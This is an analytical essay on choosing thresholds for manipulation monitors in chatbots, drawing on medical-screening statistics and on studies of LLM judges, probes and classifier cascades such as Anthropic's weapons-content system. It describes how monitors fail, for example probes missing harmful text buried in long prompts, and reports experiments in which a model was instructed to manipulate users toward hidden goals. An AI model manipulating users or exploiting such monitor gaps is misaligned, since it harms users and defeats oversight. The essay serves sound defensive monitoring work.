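The blood test did find cancers earlier. Compared with no screening, it led to 47% more diagnoses at stage I, the earliest stage, and 24.5% fewer at stage IV, the latest. But neither kind of screening significantly reduced deaths. Menon and colleagues think the cancers found earlier were probably so aggressive that earlier treatment didn't change the outcome.

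*Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, an earlier report on the trial, estimated that the blood test reduced deaths by 15%, although this wasn't statistically significant. With longer follow-up, the estimate shrank to 4%. In the earlier report, 488 women in the blood-test group had surgery that found no cancer, while screening detected cancer in 212. In the ultrasound group, the numbers were 1,634 and 164. About 3% of the operations that found no cancer led to complications.

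Overdiagnosis, a different problem, means correctly finding a condition that would never have caused harm. Menon and colleagues describe four early trials of lung cancer screening in which the screened groups had more diagnoses but no fewer late-stage cancers, which suggests that many of the extra cancers were harmless. UKCTOCS showed no clear sign of overdiagnosis, since cancer was about equally common in all three groups.

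A manipulation monitor could flag a conversation correctly and still prevent no financial loss. If the savings app's customer never intended to invest and ignored the false deadline, there would be no loss to prevent. If she had already moved the money, the flag would come too late. Both flags would still count as correct in the monitor's precision.

### How often does manipulation change what people do?

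Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that many manipulative replies may have little effect. The team ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. One group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. A second talked to a version with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and a third read information cards.

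The researchers counted cues only in the public policy studies. In those studies, the version told to manipulate used cues in 30.3% of its replies, and the other version used them in 8.8%. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they strengthened or reversed people's beliefs, or persuaded them to sign a petition. Both had more effect than the cards.

Results for the other subjects were mixed. In finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened existing preferences in more people than the other version did, but it didn't persuade significantly more people to switch preferences or invest their bonus. In health, it reversed more people's preferences.

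Contrary to expectation, participants were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't establish that appeals to fear are harmless, since the model may, for instance, have used fear more often with people who were already resisting. The stakes were also low, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for months might respond differently from a paid participant in an experiment.

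One reply is that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm and, citing the philosopher Robert Noggle, treat it as a real harm that other considerations could outweigh. If they are right, overdiagnosis is less of a problem for manipulation than for cancer, because a tumour that never grows does no comparable wrong.

The reply is persuasive, but it supports blocking and training more than logging. Blocking would have prevented a failed attempt and training might prevent the next one, but a log entry can't undo an attempt that has already happened. By the same reasoning, an operator that counts failed manipulation as a harm should also count its own mistakes. Reading a private conversation arguably wrongs the user even if she never finds out, and withholding honest advice interferes with her ability to decide for herself.

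### Wilson and Jungner's criteria

*Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* notes that screening should do more good than harm, since doctors offer it to people who haven't asked for it. A monitor that checks users' conversations without their asking should meet the same standard. The best-known criteria for deciding whether to screen come from a 1968 World Health Organization monograph by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner. The table paraphrases their ten principles and adds a matching question for operators.

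| Principle | Question about a manipulation monitor |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | How many users does manipulation harm, and how badly? |
| An accepted treatment exists | Does any response to a flag actually help? |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Are there enough trained reviewers? |
| The condition has a recognisable early stage | Can the monitor flag manipulation before the user acts on it? |
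| A suitable test exists | Are its error rates low enough for live traffic? |
| The test is acceptable to the population | Do users accept that software and staff may read their conversations? |
| Doctors understand how the condition develops | How often does attempted manipulation lead to harm? |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | How severe must a case be for each response? |
| The cost is reasonable compared with other medical spending | Would the money do more good if spent on making the model less manipulative? |
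| Screening is a continuing process | Will the operator keep checking as models and users change? |

*Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) traces many of these principles to earlier American work. A 1957 list already included the points that a correct finding is worth more if early detection improves the patient's chances, and that false positives burden follow-up services and discredit screening.

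The questions about treatment and how the condition develops are probably the hardest to answer for manipulation monitors. UKCTOCS needed a large unscreened group to show that finding cancers earlier hadn't saved lives. An operator could similarly add cautions to a random half of flagged replies and compare what users do next. Withholding help from users in severe cases would be harder to justify.

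### Monitoring everything or only some topics

Operators can avoid many false alarms by monitoring only topics where manipulation is relatively common, such as relationships and health. In the invented example below, the monitor catches 80% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones.

| | Sensitive topics | Other topics | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
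| Manipulative conversations | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 360 | 760 |
| False alarms | 995 | 8,996 | 9,991 |
| Precision | 29% | 3.8% | 7.1% |

Monitoring only the sensitive topics avoids 90% of the false alarms but gives up 47% of the correct flags. Suppose the operator responds to flags with cautions, which had a break-even precision of 4.8% in the earlier example. Cautions on the other topics would do more harm than good, because precision there is only 3.8%. The operator should check precision for each topic, because someone looking only at the overall precision of 7.1% would miss this problem.

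The benefit of targeting may be smaller in practice, because emotional conversations probably cause more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations about sensitive topics, its precision there would be 12% instead of 29%. Targeting also concentrates the loss of privacy on people discussing illnesses and break-ups.

A targeted monitor would miss a shopping assistant that invents deadlines, or a coding assistant that misleads users into buying its maker's products. It could also miss a conversation that starts with code and turns to the user's marriage, if the system assigns topics from the opening messages. The operator wouldn't notice if manipulation became more common in topics the monitor doesn't cover. One compromise is to monitor everything, log flags from low-prevalence topics without acting on them, and add cautions in topics where enough flags are correct.

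## Where should the threshold be set?

Raising the threshold, like monitoring fewer topics, avoids false alarms but loses some correct flags. The best threshold is higher when manipulation is rarer and lower when a miss is worse relative to a false alarm. It also depends on how well the monitor's scores separate manipulative cases from benign ones. In the main example below, where one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, the best threshold catches either a fifth or three quarters of the manipulation, depending only on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

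### Two overlapping distributions

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates signal detection theory with a test for glaucoma. In its example, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so a threshold anywhere in that range produces some errors. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy eyes.

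A monitor's scores overlap in the same way. In the simplest model, the scores for benign and manipulative cases form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). A d′ of 0 means the scores don't distinguish manipulative cases from benign ones at all, and a d′ of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.983. Lowering the threshold traces out the ROC curve but doesn't change d′.

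Under this model, one pair of error rates is enough to calculate d′. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.7%) is about 2. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the two averages. Raising c makes a judge flag less often.

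Applying the formulas to the judges that Srivastav and colleagues tested without category definitions gives a new view of their results.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 66% | 1.6 | −1.2 |

The four judges were about equally good at telling manipulative replies from benign ones and differed mainly in how readily they flagged replies. Describing the category made GPT-4.1 better at telling them apart, raising its d′ from 1.7 to 2.5. These values are rough because they come from rates averaged over ten categories.

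### The optimal threshold

Suppose a conversation's score implies a probability q that it is manipulative. Leaving it alone risks a miss, with an expected cost of q × cost of a miss. Flagging it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm. Each cost is the difference from the correct decision: a miss compared with a correct flag, and a false alarm compared with correctly leaving a benign case alone. Flagging is better when:

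q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the conversation is manipulative. As with a flag, these odds equal the odds before seeing the score multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio, which is the height of the manipulative curve at that score divided by the height of the benign one. Rearranging gives the rule:

flag if likelihood ratio > [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

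Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The required likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold.

For two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(required likelihood ratio)/d′. The next table applies this formula at a prevalence of 0.1% to a monitor with a d′ of 3, which is higher than that of any judge above.

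| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Required likelihood ratio | Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9 | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% | 29% |
| 100 | 9.99 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 6% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold lets almost four fifths of the manipulation pass. In a million conversations, the monitor would make 211 correct flags and 72 false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would produce 768 correct flags and about 11,700 false alarms. Precision would then be only 6%, even though the threshold is well chosen.

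The rule applies to the weakest flag, not the average one. With a cost ratio of 100, a conversation exactly at the threshold has about a 1% chance of being manipulative, even though 6% of all flags are correct. Break-even precision, from the previous section, applies to a whole set of flags, so a set can pass that test while its weakest flags still do more harm than good. Raising the threshold would remove those flags.

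### From scores to probabilities

Operators rarely know the shapes of the two curves, but they can still apply the rule if the monitor's scores are accurate probabilities on some test set. The savings app's monitor gave a conversation a score of 0.83. Suppose that on a balanced test set, 83% of cases with that score are manipulative. The odds are 0.83 to 0.17, or 4.9 to 1, and because the set is balanced, 4.9 is also the likelihood ratio. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the odds become 4.9 to 999, so the probability that the conversation is manipulative is about 0.5%.

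*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) describes the same correction for medical studies in which the proportion of sick people is higher than in the population. After this correction, a conversation that scores 0.70, the app's threshold, has only a 0.23% chance of being manipulative, so flagging it makes sense only if a miss is at least 428 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would have to be 0.999.

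### When the curves have different widths

Real scores may not form two curves of equal width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well three language models told correct from incorrect factual answers over 168,000 trials. It found unequal widths in all three, with ratios mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. Nobody has shown that manipulation scores have the same property, but even a moderate difference in width changes which monitor is better at strict thresholds.

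In the table below, benign scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the averages are always 3 apart.

| Standard deviation of manipulative scores | AUROC | Sensitivity at a 6.7% false-positive rate | Sensitivity at a 0.007% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.994 | 99% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.983 | 93% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 0.952 | 84% | 30% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC catches the least manipulation at the strict threshold. When a monitor's scores for manipulative traffic vary widely, more of them lie far above nearly all benign scores, so the monitor catches more at a strict threshold. More of them also lie among the benign scores, which lowers its AUROC.

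Hard negatives can thicken the upper tail of the benign curve too. If 1% of benign conversations are hard negatives whose scores average 2 instead of 0, the false-positive rate at the threshold of 3.80 rises from 0.007% to 0.043%, and precision falls from 75% to 33%. An operator should therefore choose the threshold from real scores and use the bell-curve model to understand how prevalence and costs affect it.

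### Judges that only answer yes or no

If a prompted judge returns only a verdict, it has already applied a threshold that the operator can't move. The operator also can't tell from a single pair of error rates how the judge would perform at a stricter threshold. Given a category description, GPT-4.1 had a sensitivity of 88% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If its verdicts were based on an underlying score and the curves were equally wide, it would catch about 26% of manipulative replies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would catch 6% with the narrower manipulative curve from the last table and 49% with the wider one.

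One solution is to recover a score from the judge. Before a language model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the operator can use the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses these probabilities to measure how well models discriminate, regardless of their criterion. The operator can do this only if the provider makes the probabilities available.

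Asking the judge how confident it is can also help. In a pilot for *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. None recognised more than 16% of the AI messages with any of five prompts. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, so most of what it could detect was missing from its yes-or-no answers. Confidence ratings aren't always useful, though, since the smallest model's ratings ranked human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A five-point scale also offers only four thresholds, and even the strictest may flag far too many benign conversations.

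Rewording the prompt moves a judge's threshold less predictably. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that system prompts had more effect on models' readiness to refuse than on their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. An operator could tell the judge that only one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, but the judge may not adjust by the right amount. When Laubrock stated a base rate to open-weight models, those without assistant training adjusted their answers too little, and most of those with it adjusted too much.

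Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, isn't a clean way to set the threshold either. Cacioli found that changing it affected both the criterion and how well the models discriminated.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is a single number for comparing monitors or thresholds once the operator has decided how bad each type of error is. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced it for medical prediction models in *Decision curve analysis*. The calculation starts from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are 1 to 4.

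For a manipulation monitor, let t be the lowest probability of manipulation that justifies acting. Then:

net benefit = correct flags per case − false alarms per case × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in correct flags, so a net benefit of 300 per million conversations is as good as 300 correct flags and no false alarms. Flagging nothing always gives a net benefit of zero.

In the earlier example of a million conversations with a prevalence of 0.1%, GPT-4.1 made 880 correct flags and 99,900 false alarms. If t is 1%, each false alarm counts as 1/99 of a correct flag, and the net benefit is 880 − 1,009 = −129, so the operator would do better to switch the monitor off. If t is 0.5%, each false alarm counts as 1/199, and the net benefit is 880 − 502 = 378. The net benefit is zero when t is 0.87%, which is also the monitor's precision.

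The monitor must also do better than acting on every conversation. That strategy catches all 1,000 manipulative conversations but harms everyone else, so it beats this monitor only if t is below about 0.013%. Acting on every conversation might make sense when the response is almost harmless, such as a permanent notice that the chatbot can be wrong.

### What if nobody knows the costs?

Every threshold implies a judgment about how many needless cautions are as bad as one manipulated user, even if the operator chose it because it was a round number. Operators may not be able to say what that number should be, but Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, argues that a rough idea of which error is worse, and by how much, is enough.

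A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of t, so it can be used with only a rough idea of t. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the axes as "benefit" and "preference", and recommending a test if it has the highest benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) fixed such a range in advance, from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary follow-up checks, and at 30%, as much as about 2.

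The following table gives the net benefit per million conversations for the four judges without category definitions, at a prevalence of 0.1%.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | t | o3 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | −119 | −1,268 | −2,996 | −12,207 |
| 100 | 1% | 180 | −269 | −1,098 | −5,613 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 420 | 530 | 420 | −339 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 465 | 680 | 705 | 650 |
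| 5,000 | 0.02% | 474 | 710 | 762 | 848 |

The operator can choose a judge without knowing exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is less than 62 times as bad, none of these judges is worth using. Between 62 and 280 times, o3 is best, and between 280 and about 1,280 times, GPT-5.4 is best. An operator who puts the ratio between 100 and 200 can therefore use o3. One who can't decide between 50 and 5,000 should estimate the ratio more closely before comparing more monitors, because those two values lead to different choices.

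With a movable threshold, moderate errors in estimating the cost ratio do limited damage. Suppose the true ratio is 100 for the monitor with a d′ of 3. The best threshold has a net benefit of 651 per million. A threshold chosen for a ratio of 30 gives 592, and one chosen for 300 gives 578, so a threefold error in either direction loses about a tenth of the benefit. Tenfold errors lose more. A threshold chosen for a ratio of 10 gives 474, and one chosen for 1,000 gives only 266 because it produces many more false alarms.

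### Rules that leave out the costs

Operators and researchers often choose thresholds by simpler rules. The next table compares some of these rules for the same monitor, again at a prevalence of 0.1% and a true cost ratio of 100.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision | Net benefit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 77% | 1.2% | 6% | 651 |
| Youden's index | 93% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 266 |
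| False-positive rate capped at 0.1% | 46% | 0.1% | 32% | 454 |
| Flag rate equal to prevalence (0.1%) | 40% | 0.06% | 40% | 399 |
| Budget of 500 flags per million (0.05%) | 30% | 0.02% | 59% | 294 |

One rule is to choose the threshold that maximises **Youden's index**, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but when manipulation is rare, one percentage point of the false-positive rate covers far more conversations than one point of sensitivity. Smits shows that the index therefore implies a weighting of misses against false alarms that depends on prevalence. A miss counts as much as one false alarm at 50% prevalence and as much as 999 at 0.1%. Smits thinks this can suit screening for a rare disease if a positive result only leads to a visit to the doctor, but he warns against using the index by default. In an example by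 Rousson and Zumbrunn about deaths from heart disease, the threshold that maximised the index soon became worse than treating everyone or no one as t moved away from the prevalence.

The thresholds this index selects also vary widely across kinds of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used it to set thresholds for detectors of AI-written text. For Pangram, a commercial detector, the best threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for novels. They chose these thresholds on the same texts they used to measure errors, so the measured errors are a best case for each detector.

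**A cap on the false-positive rate** is easier to explain to users and managers. The operator chooses the largest share of benign conversations it will tolerate flagging, then uses the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. Jabarian and Imas call such limits policy caps and recommend them for comparing detectors, because detectors score on different scales. A cap still implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the table, a cap of 0.1% is optimal only if a miss is about 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the prevalence were 1%, the same cap would imply that a miss is slightly less bad than a false alarm.

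Instead of using a cap, Kramár and colleagues set the threshold of their cyberattack monitor to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives among ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks. Because the weights multiply rates rather than numbers of cases, the relative cost they imply for a single error depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a miss would count as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, even though misses have the smaller weight. Kramár and colleagues explain that the weights partly reflect how rare attacks are. An operator who copied them for a service with a different prevalence would be assuming different relative costs.

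**A fixed flag rate** means flagging a set share of conversations, such as the highest-scoring 0.05%. It keeps the workload predictable, but a flag rate below the prevalence limits sensitivity. If 0.1% of conversations are manipulative and the monitor flags 0.05%, it can catch at most half of the manipulative ones, even if every flag is correct. With a d′ of 3, it catches 30% of them.

Setting the flag rate equal to the prevalence removes the ceiling and produces as many misses as false alarms, 595 of each per million in the table. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) uses this rule to estimate how common an impairment is, because the two kinds of error then cancel out. It does not recommend the rule for screening or diagnosis, where the errors usually have different consequences.

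**A review budget** sets the number of flags to the number of conversations staff can read. At two minutes each, 500 flags take almost 17 hours. The budget should be a maximum, not a target, because reading conversations that score below the optimal threshold does more harm than good, even when reviewers have time.

When reviewers don't have time to read every flagged conversation, they find far more manipulation by reading those with the highest scores. With a cost ratio of 100, the optimal threshold produces about 12,400 flags per million conversations. Reviewers would find about 31 manipulative conversations by reading 500 flags at random, 296 by reading the 500 with the highest scores, and 768 by reading them all. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) call the value that remains under such limits the realised net benefit, and calculate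 it for a model used to allocate three intensive-care beds. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovers some of the lost value, but each false positive then costs more. A company could similarly borrow staff from other work to review its highest-scoring conversations.

### How many benign conversations does a strict threshold need?

A strict threshold depends on the few benign conversations with the highest scores, so placing it accurately takes a large sample. The table gives two sample sizes for each target false-positive rate. If the smaller sample contains no false alarms, we can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below the target. The larger sample would contain about 100 false alarms at the target rate, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% of its value.

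| Target false-positive rate | Benign conversations needed, with no false alarms | Benign conversations needed to estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

The strictest false-alarm cap that Jabarian and Imas tested was 0.01%, but they had only 1,992 human-written texts. One false alarm would have meant a rate of 0.05%, so a detector could meet the cap only by raising none. Even then, its true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.15%, fifteen times the cap.

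A large chatbot company can easily collect a million conversations, and reviewers need to label only those that score above the proposed threshold. They can't skip the labeling and assume these are all benign. At a threshold that flags 0.05% of traffic, 59% of the conversations flagged by the monitor with a d′ of 3 would be manipulative. Counting them as false positives would make the false-positive rate look more than twice as high as it is, and the operator would raise the threshold unnecessarily.

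Companies without that much traffic can choose a less strict threshold that they can verify, and act on flags only in ways that do little harm when a flag is wrong.

### A threshold for each response

Responses to a flag differ in how much harm they do when the flag is wrong, so one threshold can't suit them all. Swets and colleagues note that a test can have two or three thresholds at once, with stronger actions for higher probabilities.

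In the previous section's invented example, a caution broke even at a 4.8% probability of manipulation and a block at 25%. The 25% threshold applies only if the alternative to blocking is doing nothing. If the operator could add a caution instead, blocking does 10 more units of good than the caution when the conversation is manipulative (30 instead of 20) and 9 more units of harm when it is benign (10 instead of 1). The operator should therefore block only when the probability of manipulation is above 9/19, or about 47%.

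Suppose the operator also logs every conversation with at least a 1% chance of being manipulative, including those that receive a caution or a block. The table shows how the monitor with a d′ of 3 would handle a million conversations at a prevalence of 0.1%. As in the savings app's example, the scores are probabilities calibrated on a balanced test set.

| Response | Probability of manipulation | Score | Manipulative conversations | Benign conversations |
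|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 1% to 4.8% | 0.91 to 0.98 | 189 | 9,054 |
| Log and caution | 4.8% to 47% | 0.98 to 0.999 | 356 | 2,440 |
| Log and block | Above 47% | Above 0.999 | 222 | 83 |

With a single threshold at 0.91, the operator would have to choose between blocking more than 11,000 honest replies and merely logging 222 conversations that it had good reason to block. The scores required for a caution and for a block differ by less than 0.02, so a monitor that rounds its scores to one decimal place would be useless for this purpose. The savings app's conversation scored 0.83 and would trigger none of the three responses, even though the deadline it gave was false.

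## Do second checks and longer histories make flags more reliable?

Blocking in the last example required a score above 0.999, which is hard to reach with a single check. An operator can also gather more evidence, by running a more accurate check on the conversations that a cheaper one flags or by judging many messages together. Both can greatly raise precision, but only if the new evidence isn't wrong about the same conversations as the old.

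### Screening first, confirming later

In a cascade, a screener that needs little compute runs on all the traffic, and a slower, more accurate check runs only on what the screener flags. The screener can raise many false alarms because its flags lead only to another check. Similarly, before diagnosing breast cancer, doctors follow up a suspicious screening mammogram with more images and sometimes a biopsy, which would be far too invasive to offer every woman.

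Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations are manipulative. The screener flags 90% of the manipulative conversations and 10% of the benign ones. The second check keeps 80% of the manipulative conversations it receives and 1% of the benign ones.

| | Manipulative | Benign | Share manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the screener | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
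| Still flagged after the second check | 720 | 999 | 42% |

Each stage multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is 90/10 = 9 for the screener and 80/1 = 80 for the second check. Together they multiply the odds by 720, from 1:999 to 720:999.

The misses also add up. The screener misses 100 manipulative conversations and the second check misses another 180, so the cascade catches 72%. Even a perfect second check couldn't recover the first 100, because it never receives them. The operator should therefore set the screener's threshold low, even though each extra percentage point of benign traffic that the screener flags adds about 10,000 second checks per million conversations.

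### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 1% in this example is the share of the screener's false alarms that the second check also flags. Developers more often measure a check's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, where it may be much lower. A high proportion of the screener's false alarms are hard negatives, such as blunt medical warnings, which the second check can also wrongly flag. If it flags 20% of the screener's false alarms instead of 1%, 19,980 remain and precision falls from 42% to about 3.5%.

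A second check with a 1% false-positive rate across all benign traffic could still leave precision low if it makes the same mistakes as the screener. If its errors are independent of the screener's, precision is 42%. If the screener has already flagged every benign conversation that the second check would flag, 9,990 false alarms remain and precision is under 7%. The operator can find out which case is closer to the truth only by testing the second check on the screener's false alarms.

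Running the same judge again is the easiest second check, but probably the least independent. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) had a language model evaluate each dialogue five times for signs that a user was treating a chatbot as a friend or partner, then combined the verdicts at three levels of strictness. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of benign dialogues at random each time, all five verdicts would be wrong for only one benign dialogue in 100,000. But if it flagged the same 10% every time because it misread affectionate language, requiring a unanimous vote would remove none of those false flags. The study used 30 dialogues, all written by Claude. Even if all 30 had been benign and none had been flagged, the true false-positive rate could plausibly have been as high as 10%.

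A second check is more useful if it has information the screener lacks. In the savings app's conversation, for example, a check that looked up the fund's closing date could show whether the deadline was real.

### Anthropic's cascade for weapons-related content

AI companies already use cascades for other kinds of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's systems for stopping Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the two-stage version, a small language model read every exchange and escalated about 10% of traffic to a model roughly three times as expensive, so the small model accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

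The final version screens traffic with a probe that reads Claude's activations as it writes. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, so the second check doesn't simply overrule the first. This version needs about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage version.

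In a December 2025 trial on live traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's earlier system, published in 2025, had flagged 0.38%. The paper's comparison of four systems shows that not all of that improvement comes from the cascade.

| System | Flag rate on live traffic | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
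| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final version with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The first row is a version of the older design, and it already flagged far less than 0.38%. Adding a screener to the single classifier barely changed the flag rate or the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, so its main benefit was making the system less expensive to run. Testers found the fewest weaknesses per query in the final version, but they found only one, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

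A flag rate on live traffic doesn't measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. At 0.05%, the system flags 500 queries in every million. If 50 of the million were real attempts to get help with weapons and the system caught them all, 10% of its flags would be correct. If there were only five, 1% would be. The flag rate does mean that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. That is well below the rates of the manipulation judges described earlier, though manipulation may be harder to distinguish from ordinary conversation than weapons-related content is.

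Cunningham and colleagues also found some evidence on shared errors when they scored about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain harmful information. The scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. A probe and a text classifier may therefore work well together for detecting manipulation too.

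However, this test mainly shows that the two checks rarely miss the same attacks. They could still raise false alarms on the same benign conversations, and when harmful persuasion is rare, shared false alarms matter more than shared misses. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so the second check would have to remove them.

### Sending only the uncertain cases

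Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system lets a request through if a probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it immediately if the score is above an upper threshold. It sends only the requests in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes the final decision.

The cascade, with Gemini judging about 8% of requests, had a lower weighted error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, and it missed fewer attacks than Gemini alone. At one setting, it outperformed Gemini at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

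When manipulation is rare, this design can produce many false flags, because it flags conversations above the upper threshold without a second check. If 0.1% of benign conversations scored that high and only 0.1% of traffic was manipulative, at most about half of those immediate flags would be correct. An operator could instead require a second check for every flag and use the probe alone only to clear conversations. This would add few checks, since few conversations score that high.

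In the earlier tests on long prompts, some probes missed harmful passages surrounded by large amounts of harmless text. In a cascade, a probe with that weakness would clear such a conversation, and Gemini would never check it.

### What a screener loses

In their disempowerment study of Claude traffic, Sharma and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to screen conversations. They found that it kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential or a comparable risk factor, such as a vulnerable user.

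If Haiku missed severe cases of reality distortion potential at the same rate, correcting for the misses would raise their estimated prevalence from 0.076% to about 0.085%. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about false alarms. But the misses would matter to an operator trying to protect individual users, because one case in ten would never reach the main check.

The true loss could also be larger, because the reference labels for this test appear to have come from Claude Opus 4.5, the study's main classifier, rather than from people. A comparison with Opus measures how often Haiku discards conversations that Opus would have rated as worrying. It doesn't count conversations where both models miss gentle pressure spread over many messages.

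Sharma and colleagues also instructed Haiku to exclude conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they didn't think Claude should empower such users. That makes sense for a study of empowerment, but a manipulation monitor that copied the rule would stop protecting anyone who had asked for something harmful earlier in the conversation.

### Checking every message

A low false-positive rate per message can become a high rate per conversation or per user. If errors are independent, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per message wrongly flags 9.5% of benign 100-message conversations and 63% of users who receive 1,000 benign messages. To keep the rate at 0.1% for a 100-message conversation, the operator would need a rate of about 0.001% per message.

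Repeated mammograms have the same problem. At the 9% false-positive rate in the American data described earlier, 61% of women would have at least one false positive in ten annual screenings if results were independent. The study's estimate was 56%, so independence is a reasonable approximation there.

The assumption that flags are independent seems to be worse for chatbots. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that warned 45 people about risks in chatbots' replies. In the first week, when the warnings were hidden, its auditing model flagged 43% of 3,171 replies. The average conversation had about six replies. If flags were independent, about 97% of conversations of that length would have had at least one, but only 64% of all conversations did. Many conversations were probably shorter than average, which explains some of the gap, but flags probably also cluster within conversations.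 A monitor that flags 43% of replies is either detecting something common or mostly wrong.

When a probe checks a reply as the model writes it, one high score among thousands of tokens could stop the reply. To prevent that, Cunningham and colleagues averaged their probe's scores over 16 tokens in training and used a moving average in deployment. Averaging reduces the effect of an isolated spike but still lets a run of high scores raise a flag.

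An operator can similarly require several flags across messages before acting. The next table uses invented conversations of 100 messages each, and 0.1% of the conversations are manipulative. Each manipulative conversation contains 20 manipulative messages, and the monitor has a 30% chance of flagging each one. The false-positive rate is 0.1% per message.

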